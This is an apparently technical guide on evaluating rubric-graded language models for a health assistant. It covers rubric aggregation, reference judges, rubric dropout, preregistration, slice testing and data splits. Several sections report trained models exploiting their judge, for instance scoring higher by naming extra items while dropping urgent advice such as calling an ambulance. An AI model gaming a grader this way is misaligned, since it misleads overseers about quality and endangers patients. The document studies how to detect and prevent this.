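The study traces much of the loss to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for missing one criterion by meeting others. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might have ten equally weighted criteria, of which one, telling the patient to call an ambulance, is decisive. An answer that misses only that criterion gets 90% of the points under the weighted sum. It gets 50% under a joint rule that sorts the criteria into two groups of five and gives half the points for each group in which the answer meets all five.

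| Answer | Weighted sum | Two joint groups |
|---|---|---|
| Misses only the decisive criterion | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Meets the decisive criterion, the other four in its group and one more | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Meets the decisive criterion and five others, but completes neither group | 0.6 | 0 |

The weighted sum scores the answer that omits the ambulance 0.3 points higher. The joint rule can remove this advantage, but at best it produces a tie, and it gives no points to an answer that has the decisive advice but completes neither group. An answer can still make up for failing one group by earning the points for the other.

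Giving the decisive criterion more weight helps only if the weight is large enough. At triple weight, the answer without the ambulance still scores higher, 9/12 to 8/12. The order reverses only when the decisive criterion counts for more than four of the other criteria combined.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found this incentive before training, by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a paraphrase that kept the meaning.

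The study then retrained the model under different rules. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording gave an appropriateness score of 34.9 instead of 26.0, recovering about a third of the loss. Rewriting each group as a single requirement, with a condition that voids it (such as delaying urgent care), gave 36.8 and raised coverage to 35.0. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall mark worked about as well, at 36.7. All three appropriateness scores remained far below the untrained model's 54.1.

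Other remedies did little. Halving the maximum answer length gave 27.1, and tripling the weight of critical criteria in the rubric gave 25.3. Merging all the criteria into a single group, which rules out all compensation, gave 36.9, but each answer then received only one all-or-nothing verdict. In about two thirds of the groups of answers, every answer got the same reward, so the advantages were zero and the model learned nothing from those groups.

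Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what their rubrics leave out, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* emphasises how the criteria are combined. Its results support both explanations. Adding a criterion that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. The two changes together raised it to 43.1. However, the added criterion covers nearly the same things as the physician criteria, so those criteria are a less independent test of its effect.

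Some fields showed no collapse. On the same four general criteria, weighted-sum training lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The study could not explain the improvement in writing.

Two judges also compared answers blindly without a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine and almost always preferred the trained model in writing. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges weighed these qualities differently.

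### Checks that can reveal exploitation

New questions reveal neither problem if the judge and the rubric stay the same. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that even new criteria may not help if the judge stays the same. The researchers trained a model on medical questions with a weak judge and tested it every 20 steps on 1,000 new questions with their own rubrics. The training judge and a stronger reference judge from another model family graded the same answers. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On new science questions, the reference judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

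A useful check therefore has to change the judge, the criteria or both:

| Check on new questions | Reveals undeserved credit | Reveals what the rubric omits |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge, same rubric | No | No |
| Judge from another family, same rubric | Yes, unless it makes the same errors | No |
| Judge from another family, held-out criteria | Only indirectly | Yes, if the new criteria cover it |
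| Judge from another family, no rubric | Only indirectly | Yes, if the judge notices it |
| Physicians, with and without the rubric | Yes | Yes |

When a second judge is used to check whether a model has learned to exploit the first, both should grade the same answers. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a model to follow complex instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On 81 validation prompts, the average score rose by 0.039, from 0.756 to 0.795. When GPT-5.4-mini was the judge, the gain was 0.023, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The smaller gain might suggest that the model had exploited the first judge, but they caution that they had generated new answers for the second judge, so they could not separate the effect of the judge from that of the new answers. The 0.039 gain is probably also too high, because they had used the same 81 prompts to pick the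 best of ten versions.

Rao and Callison-Burch also ran an experiment closer to the health team's work, in which no weights changed. A model rewrote the one-line instructions of an agent that reviews scientific papers, based on Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts. Under that judge, the agent's score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, slightly above the 0.82 it reached with instructions written by experts. Under GPT-5.4-mini, it rose from 0.58 to 0.74, slightly below the experts' 0.78. The rewritten instructions scored clearly higher than the originals under both judges, but their change in rank relative to the experts' instructions could be due to chance, because the experiment used only ten papers and the second judge again scored new reviews.

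A judge from the same family as the training judge is a poor check for overfitting. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell by 8 points according to such a judge, but by 28 points according to a judge from another family.

Held-out criteria help only if whoever writes them looks for what the rubric might have missed and keeps the criteria from anyone who tunes the system. The health team's physicians might ask whether the most urgent advice comes first, or whether the answer contains any false statement. In a comparison without a rubric, a judge sees two unlabelled answers and chooses the better one. Judges can favour an answer because of its position, so *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presented each pair in both orders and counted a win only when the judge chose the same answer both times.

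Running a panel of strong judges throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that needs no judge. They had the model answer questions with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how probable the same model found those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns to follow the rubric during training, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The measure requires access to the model's probabilities, and it cannot detect what the rubric omits, because its target is answers that follow the rubric.

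### How far to trust a reference judge

Reference judges also make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts, using a measure that weights passes and failures equally. The three panel judges scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, roughly as high as human graders score against one another. The strong training judge scored 80, so the panel was no more accurate than that judge on this test. The panel was still useful because the training had not optimised against it.

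Reference judges can also differ in strictness. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge gave the untrained model 54.1 for appropriateness and another gave the same answers 33.7, yet the two ranked eleven models in nearly the same order. The health team should therefore compare versions under one reference judge and give little weight to the gap between two judges' scores. As Yang and colleagues point out, a judge that is too strict by a constant amount cannot make one score fall while the other rises. But a judge that marks down long answers could produce this pattern as the answers grow longer, even if they were otherwise improving.

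Human grading is the best way to settle such doubts, but the health team's 1,200 graded answers are not enough because they came from earlier versions of the assistant. A judge that agrees with physicians on those answers may still misjudge the kind that optimisation produces. In the medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of verdicts before training, but by the end the panel was rejecting 65% of the judge's new credits.

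The team therefore needs physicians to grade some of the new version's answers. They could compare 100 pairs of old and new answers without seeing the rubric or knowing which version wrote each answer. If the versions were equally good, the new one would win about 50 comparisons, with a standard error of 5. Sixty or more wins would be good evidence that the new version is better, and 40 or fewer would be good evidence that it is worse.

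### Rubric dropout

Developers can repair a rubric before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes, or revise it when one of these checks exposes a gap. Yang and colleagues instead left the rubric unchanged and used rubric dropout, in which the algorithm ignores a random selection of the criteria at each training step, usually 30% to 50% of them. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. The final evaluation uses the full rubric.

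Randomly leaving out criteria at each step is meant to make reliance on any single criterion less rewarding. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, an answer that leads only because of one undeserved credit loses its whole lead half the time. An answer that is better on six criteria loses its whole lead only when all six are left out, which happens once in 64 steps on average. Near-duplicate criteria weaken this protection, since two copies of the same requirement are both left out only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested a variant that drops similar criteria together.

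Under the reference judge, dropping about half of the criteria raised the largest model's score on new science questions from 50.4% to 57.4%, averaged over steps 400 to 600. On medical questions, the gain was 2 points. Dropping 60% made the medical score slightly lower than dropping none, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what mattered.

Dropout mostly slowed the decline and did little to raise the peak. In science, the reference score still fell 16 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 22 points without it, and the two peaks were only about 2 points apart. A developer who monitored training with a reference judge and stopped at the peak would therefore get most of the benefit without dropout.

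The evidence is also thin, because Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, a medium-sized model trained on medical questions with half of the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2%, which was 3 points above the run without dropout and the largest medical gain in the study. The other scored 23.1%, which was no gain. The 7-point science gain is larger than the difference between these two runs, but it comes from comparing just one run with dropout to one without.

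## Fixing metrics, slices and decision rules in advance

The health team now has several ways to check a new version of its assistant: the judge's score, a reference judge, held-out criteria and blind comparisons by physicians. If it looks at all of them and then decides which one counts, it can usually find one that favours the new version. Preregistration prevents this by having the team write a dated evaluation plan before anyone can know the results.

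### What the plan contains

Suppose the team is deciding whether to replace version A of the assistant with version B, and has collected 800 new questions for the comparison. Before either version answers them, it writes down the following:

| Item | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | B gives acceptable answers more often than A to questions like those patients sent in October. |
| Primary metric | The judge applies the 12-criterion rubric. An answer passes if it scores at least 0.75. |
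| Aggregation | The share of the 800 questions with a passing answer, each question counted once. |
| Exclusions | None. A refusal or an empty answer fails. |
| Retries | If the scoring code cannot read a verdict, the judge grades the answer once more with the same settings. A second unreadable verdict counts as a fail. |
| Versions | Exact model identifiers, full prompts and settings for A, B and the judge. |
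| Slices | Eight, each with a written definition. |
| Smallest difference that matters | 3 percentage points. |
| Decision rule | Adopt B if its pass rate is at least 3 points higher, physicians prefer it in at least 50 of 100 blind comparisons, and the slice tests flag no decline. |
| History | The team tried 23 versions on other questions before it settled on B. |

Any of these entries can decide the outcome, even those that look like formalities. The choice of aggregation, for example, can change whether A or B wins. If A scores 0.8 on every question, while B scores 1.0 on 70% of them and 0.3 on the rest, A has the slightly higher average, 0.80 to 0.79. With a pass mark of 0.75, A also has the higher pass rate, 100% to 70%. With a pass mark of 0.9, B has the higher pass rate, 70% to 0%.

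The rule for unreadable verdicts matters just as much. Say A passes on 552 of the 800 questions, or 69%. B passes on 540, but the scoring code cannot read the verdicts on another 40 of B's answers. B loses with 67.5% if the team counts those as fails, but wins with 71% (540 out of 760) if the team drops them. Either rule is defensible, so the team has to choose one before it knows which version benefits.

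*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* recommends describing versions in more detail than most teams record. The plan should give the exact model version and the date of access, because a provider may change the model behind a product name. It should also quote prompts word for word and state limits on tokens, time and retries. If a model does the grading, the plan should include the judge's prompt and version and a rule for when the judge refuses or several judges disagree. If the team is testing an edit to the rubric, it should also name the score boundaries at which it will check the edit.

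*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* includes an entry on history, where researchers state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Without this entry, a team could try everything first and then preregister only what worked. Researchers can still lie about this, but making a false statement on record is riskier than saying nothing.

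The same paper shows how much freedom researchers have when they don't register their analysis in advance. It tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The experiment had 2,430 versions, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. Part of that spread must reflect real differences between models and questions, but a researcher could still have picked three models from different companies that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

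### Defining a slice

A system can score well on average and still perform badly for one group. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. On an error measure where lower is better, the model scored 0.35 overall, but 0.22 for women and 0.41 for men.

To look for such differences between A and B, the health team needs three things for each slice.

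Each slice needs a rule that assigns every case without looking at model outputs. "Questions about children" is too vague. "The patient is under 18; if the question gives no age, it does not belong to the slice" settles nearly every case, and someone can apply it to all 800 questions before A or B has answered any.

Selecting questions by a rule that depends on the outputs can create an apparent improvement where there is none. Suppose versions A and B each pass 70% of 200 questions, and their failures are unrelated. The team defines "hard questions" as the 60 that A failed. B passes about 42 of them, so the team could report that B fixes 70% of A's failures. But B also fails about 42 of the 140 questions that A passed, so it is no better overall. The apparent gain is smaller if the two versions tend to fail on the same questions, but it disappears only if they fail on exactly the same ones.

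The plan should set a minimum size for each slice. At a true pass rate of 70%, the standard error is about 10 points for a slice of 20 questions and 4.6 points for a slice of 100. The team can't learn much from 20 questions, so it should either collect more or say in the plan that it will report the slice without drawing conclusions.

**Direction of concern.** For children, the concern is that B passes less often than A. Other measures are ambiguous. If B tells more parents to see a doctor, that could be welcome caution or a failure to answer the question. Unless the team has said beforehand which result would worry it, it can present an increase or a decrease as good news.

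### Testing many slices at once

If the team tests each slice at the usual 5% level, a slice with no real difference has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. Chung and colleagues point out that with eight independent tests the chance of at least one false alarm is already 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. With 40 slices it is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87,

and the team should expect two false alarms on average. Overlapping slices make the calculation less exact without removing the problem.

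Two standard corrections deal with this. Both start from p-values, each of which is the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one if the versions were equally good. On drug interactions, for instance, only one of the two versions passed on 31 questions, and on 24 of those it was A. If the versions were equally good, each of the 31 would be a coin toss, and 24 or more in A's favour would happen with probability 0.0017. The team calculates the other seven p-values in the same way and sorts them:

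| Rank | Slice | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drug interactions | 0.0017 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| 2 | Children | 0.011 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 |
| 3 | Pregnancy | 0.020 | 0.00625 | 0.01875 |
| 4 | Chest pain | 0.024 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 |
| 5 | Skin problems | 0.041 | 0.00625 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | Mental health | 0.18 | 0.00625 | 0.03750 |
| 7 | Questions under 20 words | 0.35 | 0.00625 | 0.04375 |
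| 8 | Questions in Spanish | 0.62 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 |

Without a correction, the team would flag the five slices with p-values below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here eight. With that threshold, the team would flag only the drug interactions slice. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarms at 5% or less, however much the slices overlap.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure gives the slice at rank i a limit of 0.05 × i / 8. The team finds the last slice in the table whose p-value is within its limit, which is chest pain, and flags that slice and all those above it. Pregnancy is therefore flagged even though its p-value of 0.020 is slightly over its own limit. The procedure keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices at 5% or less, provided the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

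For the health team, Benjamini-Hochberg is probably the better choice. After a false alarm, the team has to recheck some answers, but if it misses a decline, pregnant patients get worse advice. When tests are meant to detect harm, a stricter correction makes the harm harder to detect, even though corrections are normally considered cautious.

A team can even exploit this. Suppose someone adds 32 unimportant slices to the list, all with p-values above 0.05. With 40 tests, the Bonferroni limit falls to 0.00125, and so does the first Benjamini-Hochberg limit. Neither method now flags anything, drug interactions included. The number of slices therefore has to be in the plan along with their definitions. (A team that tests one change after another also needs to budget its errors across those changes.)

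### Redrawing a slice after the result

The list of slices can also change after a bad result. The children slice has 80 questions, of which A passes 60 and B passes 50. Someone on the team notices that most of the losses concern teenagers:

| Age of patient | Questions | A passes | B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 50 | 36 | 35 |
| 13 to 17 | 30 | 24 | 15 |
| All under 18 | 80 | 60 | 50 |

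If the team redefines "children" as patients under 13, the slice's decline shrinks from 12.5 points to 2. The questions about teenagers join the 720 others, where nine lost passes lower the score by about one point. The team has falsified nothing, and "under 13" is an ordinary definition of a child, but the report no longer shows the worst result in the evaluation.

Dropping the slice altogether is even simpler. If the plan sets no minimum slice size, the team can always dismiss a slice with unwelcome results as too small to be reliable.

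Some revisions are legitimate, for example if the rule for children also caught questions about childbirth. The team should then report the original slice first, followed by the revised version with the date and reason for the change, so that readers can see whether the correction matters.

### Slices that a search finds

Nobody can list every important slice in advance, so researchers have written programs that search for them. Chung and colleagues built one called Slice Finder. It describes each slice by simple conditions, such as "education = doctorate", and starts with the broadest slices, adding conditions as it goes. For every slice S, it compares the model's average error μ on S with the average error on all the other cases, S′, using

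t = (μ_S − μ_S′) / √(σ_S² / n_S + σ_S′² / n_S′),

where σ² is the variance of the errors and n the number of cases. A large t means that chance is an unlikely explanation. With thousands of cases, though, even a trivial difference produces a large t, so Slice Finder also requires a minimum effect size, which measures the difference relative to the spread of the errors. Because it may examine thousands of slices, it limits false discoveries with a method that spends part of an error allowance on each test.

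FreaAI, a tool developed at IBM (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021), needs only the test cases, the correct answers and the model's predictions. To find a bad range of a numerical feature, it starts with the shortest range that holds most of the data and keeps shrinking it, checking whether accuracy rises or falls. For combinations of features, it trains small decision trees to predict where the model is wrong. It reports a slice only if accuracy is at least 4 points below the lower end of the overall confidence interval, the slice has enough errors, and the difference is statistically significant. On census data, a model that was 85% accurate overall was only about 67% accurate for people in one employment category who worked 40 to 43 hours a week.

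That last slice shows why a search result needs a further test. Nobody would have proposed 40 to 43 hours beforehand, and the program chose those limits because the errors clustered there. A p-value from the same data is too small if it is calculated as though the limits had been fixed in advance.

The health team can estimate how misleading its search would be. Ten yes-or-no features of a question define 20 slices with one condition and 180 with two. Suppose every slice had 45 answers and a true pass rate of 70%. The standard error would be 6.8 points, and the worst of 200 independent slices would score on average 2.75 standard errors below the true rate, or about 51%. Real slices overlap, so the worst one would be somewhat less extreme. Even so, chance alone could explain a pass rate of 53% on a slice the search found, such as "skin questions sent in the evening".

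It has, however, found a hypothesis that it can test on new data. It might collect 100 new evening questions about skin, with the definition unchanged. If the true pass rate is 70%, there is only about a 3% chance of 61 or fewer passes, so a result that low would be good evidence of a real weakness.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often such hypotheses hold on new images. They trained a model to detect objects in photographs and showed 15 computer-science students small groups of images. Two search programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, had picked some of the groups, and the rest were random samples of the model's errors. The students described where they thought the model did badly ("broccoli on pizza", for example). Johnson and colleagues then gathered new images matching each description and counted the description as correct if the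 model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general.

Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching images, 70 were correct. The share that were correct was 73% for groups from Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The study used one model and a demanding threshold, so these percentages may not apply to other systems.

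Convincing patterns were no more likely to be true than patterns in general, and this finding probably does carry over. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images on display were correct 60% of the time, against 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two programs. The programs look for errors, so they can select the failures from a kind of image that the model mostly handles well. People also saw different patterns in the same images, and the three students who looked at each group all gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

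### Templates for preregistration

A plan in a private file may be enough for a small team, but outsiders need a way to check its date. Researchers in other fields upload their plans to public registries that timestamp them, and several groups have adapted the practice to AI.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register their plan after the third phase, before they collect data, and complete the record after the sixth by explaining every departure from the plan. They may keep the registration private or share it only with an auditor, which is useful for safety tests that would lose their value if the details became public. Carro and colleagues also recommend getting feedback on the plan. Reviewers may ask for changes, which makes it harder to "preregister"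 an evaluation that has already been run.

PREP-Eval separates the purpose of an evaluation from its technical objectives. For example, the purpose might be to decide whether to replace A with B, and the objective to find out whether B's pass rate is 3 points higher. A team that writes down only the objective may answer it correctly and still not know what to do. Carro and colleagues worked through six examples, five applying the protocol to existing studies and one hypothetical. The examples show that the protocol fits many kinds of evaluation, but they cannot show whether using it makes results more accurate.

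Evidence on that question comes mostly from psychology. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, preregistered studies in that field tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Reduced selective reporting would produce this pattern, although researchers who preregister may also be more careful in general.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released an initial draft of its voluntary guidelines AI 800-2, announced as *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until March 31. NIST does not appear to have published a final version as of early December. The draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. According to comments from Princeton, the first two practices ask evaluators to define their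 objectives and then select benchmarks that meet them, which is the order advised here. The comments also argue that accuracy alone is too narrow an objective and that evaluators should plan to measure reliability too.

### Preregistering for the next model

Preregistration works best when the data do not yet exist. With language models, a researcher can run the whole experiment in an afternoon, register the plan in the evening and "carry it out" the next day. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way round this. P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until the result is statistically significant. Their protocol uses a model that nobody can have tried:

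1. Settle the prompts, settings and analysis on existing models.
2. Register the plan, with a rule for which future models qualify.
3. Wait for the first qualifying model to come out.
4. Run the registered plan on that model and report the result.

The rule must let an outsider tell whether any new release qualifies. It can name model families and set conditions such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. The plan must also state when the researcher will give up on a model and move to the next. In their own test, Thomas and colleagues abandoned a model if more than half of its outputs were invalid.

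Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two questions with known answers. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-generated, though almost certainly none were. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and chose the day with fewer calories, which was the later day in about half the pairs. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on each model. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or to choose the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

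The researchers registered the plan on March 25, 2026, six days before Grok 4.20 came out. Seven combinations had hacked GPT 5.4, the last model before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models in the study, 17 of 23 hacks on the reviews and 32 of 44 on the diaries failed on the next model.

These rates are less impressive when compared with how often results reached the threshold in general. In the diary task, a combination that had hacked one model hacked the next 27% of the time, but about 24% of all valid results reached the threshold. Most of those hacks were therefore probably noise, as expected when the threshold is 3 points above the truth and the standard error for 100 pairs is 5 points. In the review task, hacks did tend to persist, with 26% recurring compared with a general rate of about 12%. Waiting for a new model removed most of what a researcher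 could gain by searching, but it did not lower the underlying rate of false results. Lowering that rate requires more cases or a stricter threshold.

The protocol did not make real effects harder to find. Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the later day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs, and the next model detected the difference about as often as a second measurement with the same model. The wait would also have been short, averaging 14.5 days for someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026.

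The health team cannot use the protocol to choose the assistant, because it wants to evaluate version B rather than the next model released, but it can use the protocol to choose the judge. The plan could commit the team to regrading the answers of A and B with the first new model from another company that agrees with physicians on at least 85% of a fixed set of graded answers. Nobody can have tuned B to that judge's particular errors, though B may still benefit from errors that many judges share.

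### Room for surprises

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* argues that the low cost of these experiments is the reason to preregister them, because expensive experiments limit how many analyses a researcher can try and cheap ones need some other limit. The paper is responding to the economist John Horton and colleagues, whom it quotes and who saw little benefit in preregistration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Publishing the code does not replace preregistration, because the code reproduces the final analysis and leaves out the attempts before it.

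A more serious objection is that fixed plans could stop researchers from learning from surprises. They often discover important behaviour in a model while looking for something else. A strict plan may also require them to report an analysis they have since realised was a poor choice.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* acknowledges both drawbacks but argues that preregistration restricts only what researchers may present as a planned test. They can still explore freely and publish what they find, as long as they label it exploratory. They can also depart from the plan if they disclose and justify the change. If they expect to adapt the experiment, they can register the rules for doing so in advance. For example, they could plan to lengthen the context by 500 tokens if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, and to switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90%.

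Suppose the health team reads B's answers after the comparison and notices that B often gives adult doses when a question mentions a child's weight but not the child's age. None of the eight slices covers these questions, because the rule for children requires a stated age. The team should report and fix the problem at once, without waiting for a significance test, because it could harm patients. To estimate how common the error is, the team should write a rule that identifies such questions, add them to the next plan as a ninth slice, and count the errors in B's answers to new questions.

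## Separating fitting, development and confirmation data

A registered plan is little help if the test cases have already shaped the version under test. The health team avoided this by comparing versions A and B of its assistant on 800 new questions. Its judge is harder to check because physicians' grades are expensive. The team has only 1,200 graded answers to improve the judge, choose between versions of it and evaluate the chosen version.

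Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, chose a prompt and measured its benefit on the same cases, then tested it on new ones. They had language models look for security flaws in C and C++ functions, alongside notes from an analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that a safety check was present, which led models to miss real flaws. Liu and Gao tried four changes to the prompt, and the best raised accuracy by 18 points on 83 functions (p = 0.001 after correction for the four comparisons). On 66 functions not used to choose it, the same change raised accuracy by 8 points (p = 0.30). The gain may have been smaller partly because the new functions covered more kinds of flaw and false notes did less damage on them even before the prompt was changed.

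They then compared four further changes on a separate development set, fixed the best one and their hypotheses, and ran it once on 300 new pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. The change gained 13 points in development and 12 in this test (p = 0.002). With a second model, it gained only 6 points, which could have been due to chance.

### Who may see what

The health team divides its 1,200 graded answers into three sets with different rules:

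| | Fitting set (500) | Development set (300) | Confirmation set (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may read the answers and grades | Everyone, including an optimiser | The graders and the scoring program | The graders and the scoring program |
| What the team gets back | Every verdict and every error | One agreement rate per candidate | The result of the planned test |
| How often | Without limit | Once per candidate, with every run logged | Once |
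| What it decides | What to change in the judge | Which candidate to put forward | Whether to adopt it and what to claim |

Worked examples in the judge's prompt must come from the fitting set. Numerical settings, such as the pass mark, are part of a candidate, so the team compares them on the development set.

Someone will eventually want to read the development answers that a promising candidate got wrong. The team can allow this, but those cases then become part of the fitting set. A used confirmation set can likewise become development data. Cases can't move in the other direction, because the team can't undo what it has learned from them.

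Wahi enforced similar rules with software. The models that diagnosed failures and drafted changes received only fitting cases. After each round, the controlling program read a single pass rate from the held-out cases and raised a warning if the fitting score had risen but the held-out score had not. Wahi calls the held-out cases a test set, but under the rules above they are a development set, because their score is reported every round and can influence when the team stops. A final claim would need to be tested on other cases.

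### Choosing what to split

Suppose the 1,200 answers come from 300 questions, each answered by four earlier versions of the assistant. Answers to the same question are not independent evidence. If a program assigns the answers to the three sets at random, about 80% of the confirmation answers will share a question with at least one fitting answer.

Now the team reads the judge's errors in the fitting set and adds 30 notes to the judge's prompt, each about a single question, such as "For calf pain after a long flight, the answer must mention a blood clot." Each of these questions has three other answers, and on average one of them is in the confirmation set. If the judge had misgraded half of those 30 confirmation answers and the notes correct them, agreement rises by 15 answers out of 400, or 3.75 percentage points. The gain looks highly significant because 15 verdicts improved and none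 got worse, but the notes don't improve the judge's grading of other questions.

If the team splits by question instead, all four answers to a question go into the same set. The sets then contain 125, 75 and 100 questions, and notes about questions in the fitting set no longer raise the confirmation score.

Teams can miss leakage between training and test data even when they check for it. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (Grynets, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that converts database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. The researchers scored its output by how closely it matched a related example from the PostgreSQL documentation. Giving the agent a memory of earlier tasks raised its score by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Automatic checks had confirmed that no source code appeared in both training and test data. However, the 1,833 tasks shared only 664 reference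 examples, and 72% of the held-out tasks had a reference that also occurred in training. On the 103 held-out tasks without a shared reference, the gain was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers split the data so that training and test tasks shared no references and ran the agent again, they found no reliable gain from memory.

They also exposed the leak with a program that used no language model and copied the reference of the most similar training task. It scored 0.222, while the best language-model system scored 0.163. The health team could run a similar check before tuning begins by giving each confirmation answer the grade of the most similar fitting answer. If this rule does nearly as well as the judge, the two sets are probably too closely related.

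A bad split inflates some scores much more than others. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026) compared two ways of splitting microscope images of cervical cells. In one collection, models classified 90.5% of cells correctly when cells from the same slide could fall on both sides of the split, but 78.4% when each slide stayed on one side. In another collection, keeping cells from the same parent image together only lowered accuracy from 97.1% to 96.2%. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of how to detect false answers about scientists, keeping all questions about a person together lowered one detector's score from 0.917 to 0.908. A team can't tell how much a bad split inflates its own scores without trying both splits.

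*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) advises splitting data by the highest practical unit that keeps related cases together, such as the customer, issuer, document template or time period. For the health team, that unit might be the patient if some patients sent several questions, or the case report if the team wrote several questions from one report. Questions written from a shared template also belong in the same split.

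The right unit for splitting the data also depends on the claim. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) predicted which lines of code programmers would remove first. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the score was 0.83 when the split was by file, about 0.75 when lines added in the same commit (one saved set of changes) stayed together, and 0.72 when the model had to predict a later period. Splitting by software project gave the lowest scores, but that split measures how well the model transfers to projects it has never seen. A team that will keep using a model on the same projects needs the score for predicting a later period.

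Once the team has chosen the unit, it should assign units to sets by a method that gives the same result every time. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends a hash, a number computed from the unit's identifier. The health team could turn each question's identifier into a number from 0 to 11 and send 0 to 4 to fitting, 5 to 7 to development and 8 to 11 to confirmation. The set sizes will only approximate 500, 300 and 400, but each question will stay in its set when the team adds more data. A new random shuffle could move a question that people have already read into the confirmation set without anyone noticing.

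### When the related cases are models

A rubric can also overfit to the models whose answers its authors used to develop it. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a rubric for emotional support and used it to compare 49 models. They started with nine handwritten criteria and dropped two. A language model then proposed changes, and a program kept each one only if it raised the product of four measures, one of which was how far apart the rubric placed the models. This process added four criteria. The models used in it overlapped with those in the final comparison, so it may have favoured criteria that exaggerate differences peculiar to those models, a risk that Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

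To check for it, they rebuilt the rubric without one developer's models. The version built without Anthropic's models ranked those models in almost the same order as the original, with a correlation of 0.80 and one pair swapped. Those two figures imply that only four models were ranked, and one in six random orderings of four models would match the original ranking at least as well.

The version built without OpenAI's models correlated perfectly with the original. However, Huang and colleagues report this figure for three Anthropic models, which had helped to build that version, so it does not test the rubric on the developer they left out. This matters because their main finding is that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on a ten-point criterion for holding back advice when a user wants to be heard. It would be better to check whether that drop also appears under the rubric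 built without OpenAI's models. Overfitting is less likely here because the criterion was one of the nine handwritten ones and the loop never changed its wording.

The health team faces the same question if it wants to claim that its judge works for assistants built on another developer's model. Suppose one of the four earlier versions of its assistant ran on such a model. The team would have to remove that version's 200 answers from the fitting and development sets. Only that version's 100 answers to confirmation questions could then support the claim.

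### How many cases a confirmation set needs

Suppose the old and new judges grade the same 400 confirmation answers, and the team counts how often each agrees with the physicians. When the two judges give an answer the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that only the changed verdicts can show which judge is better.

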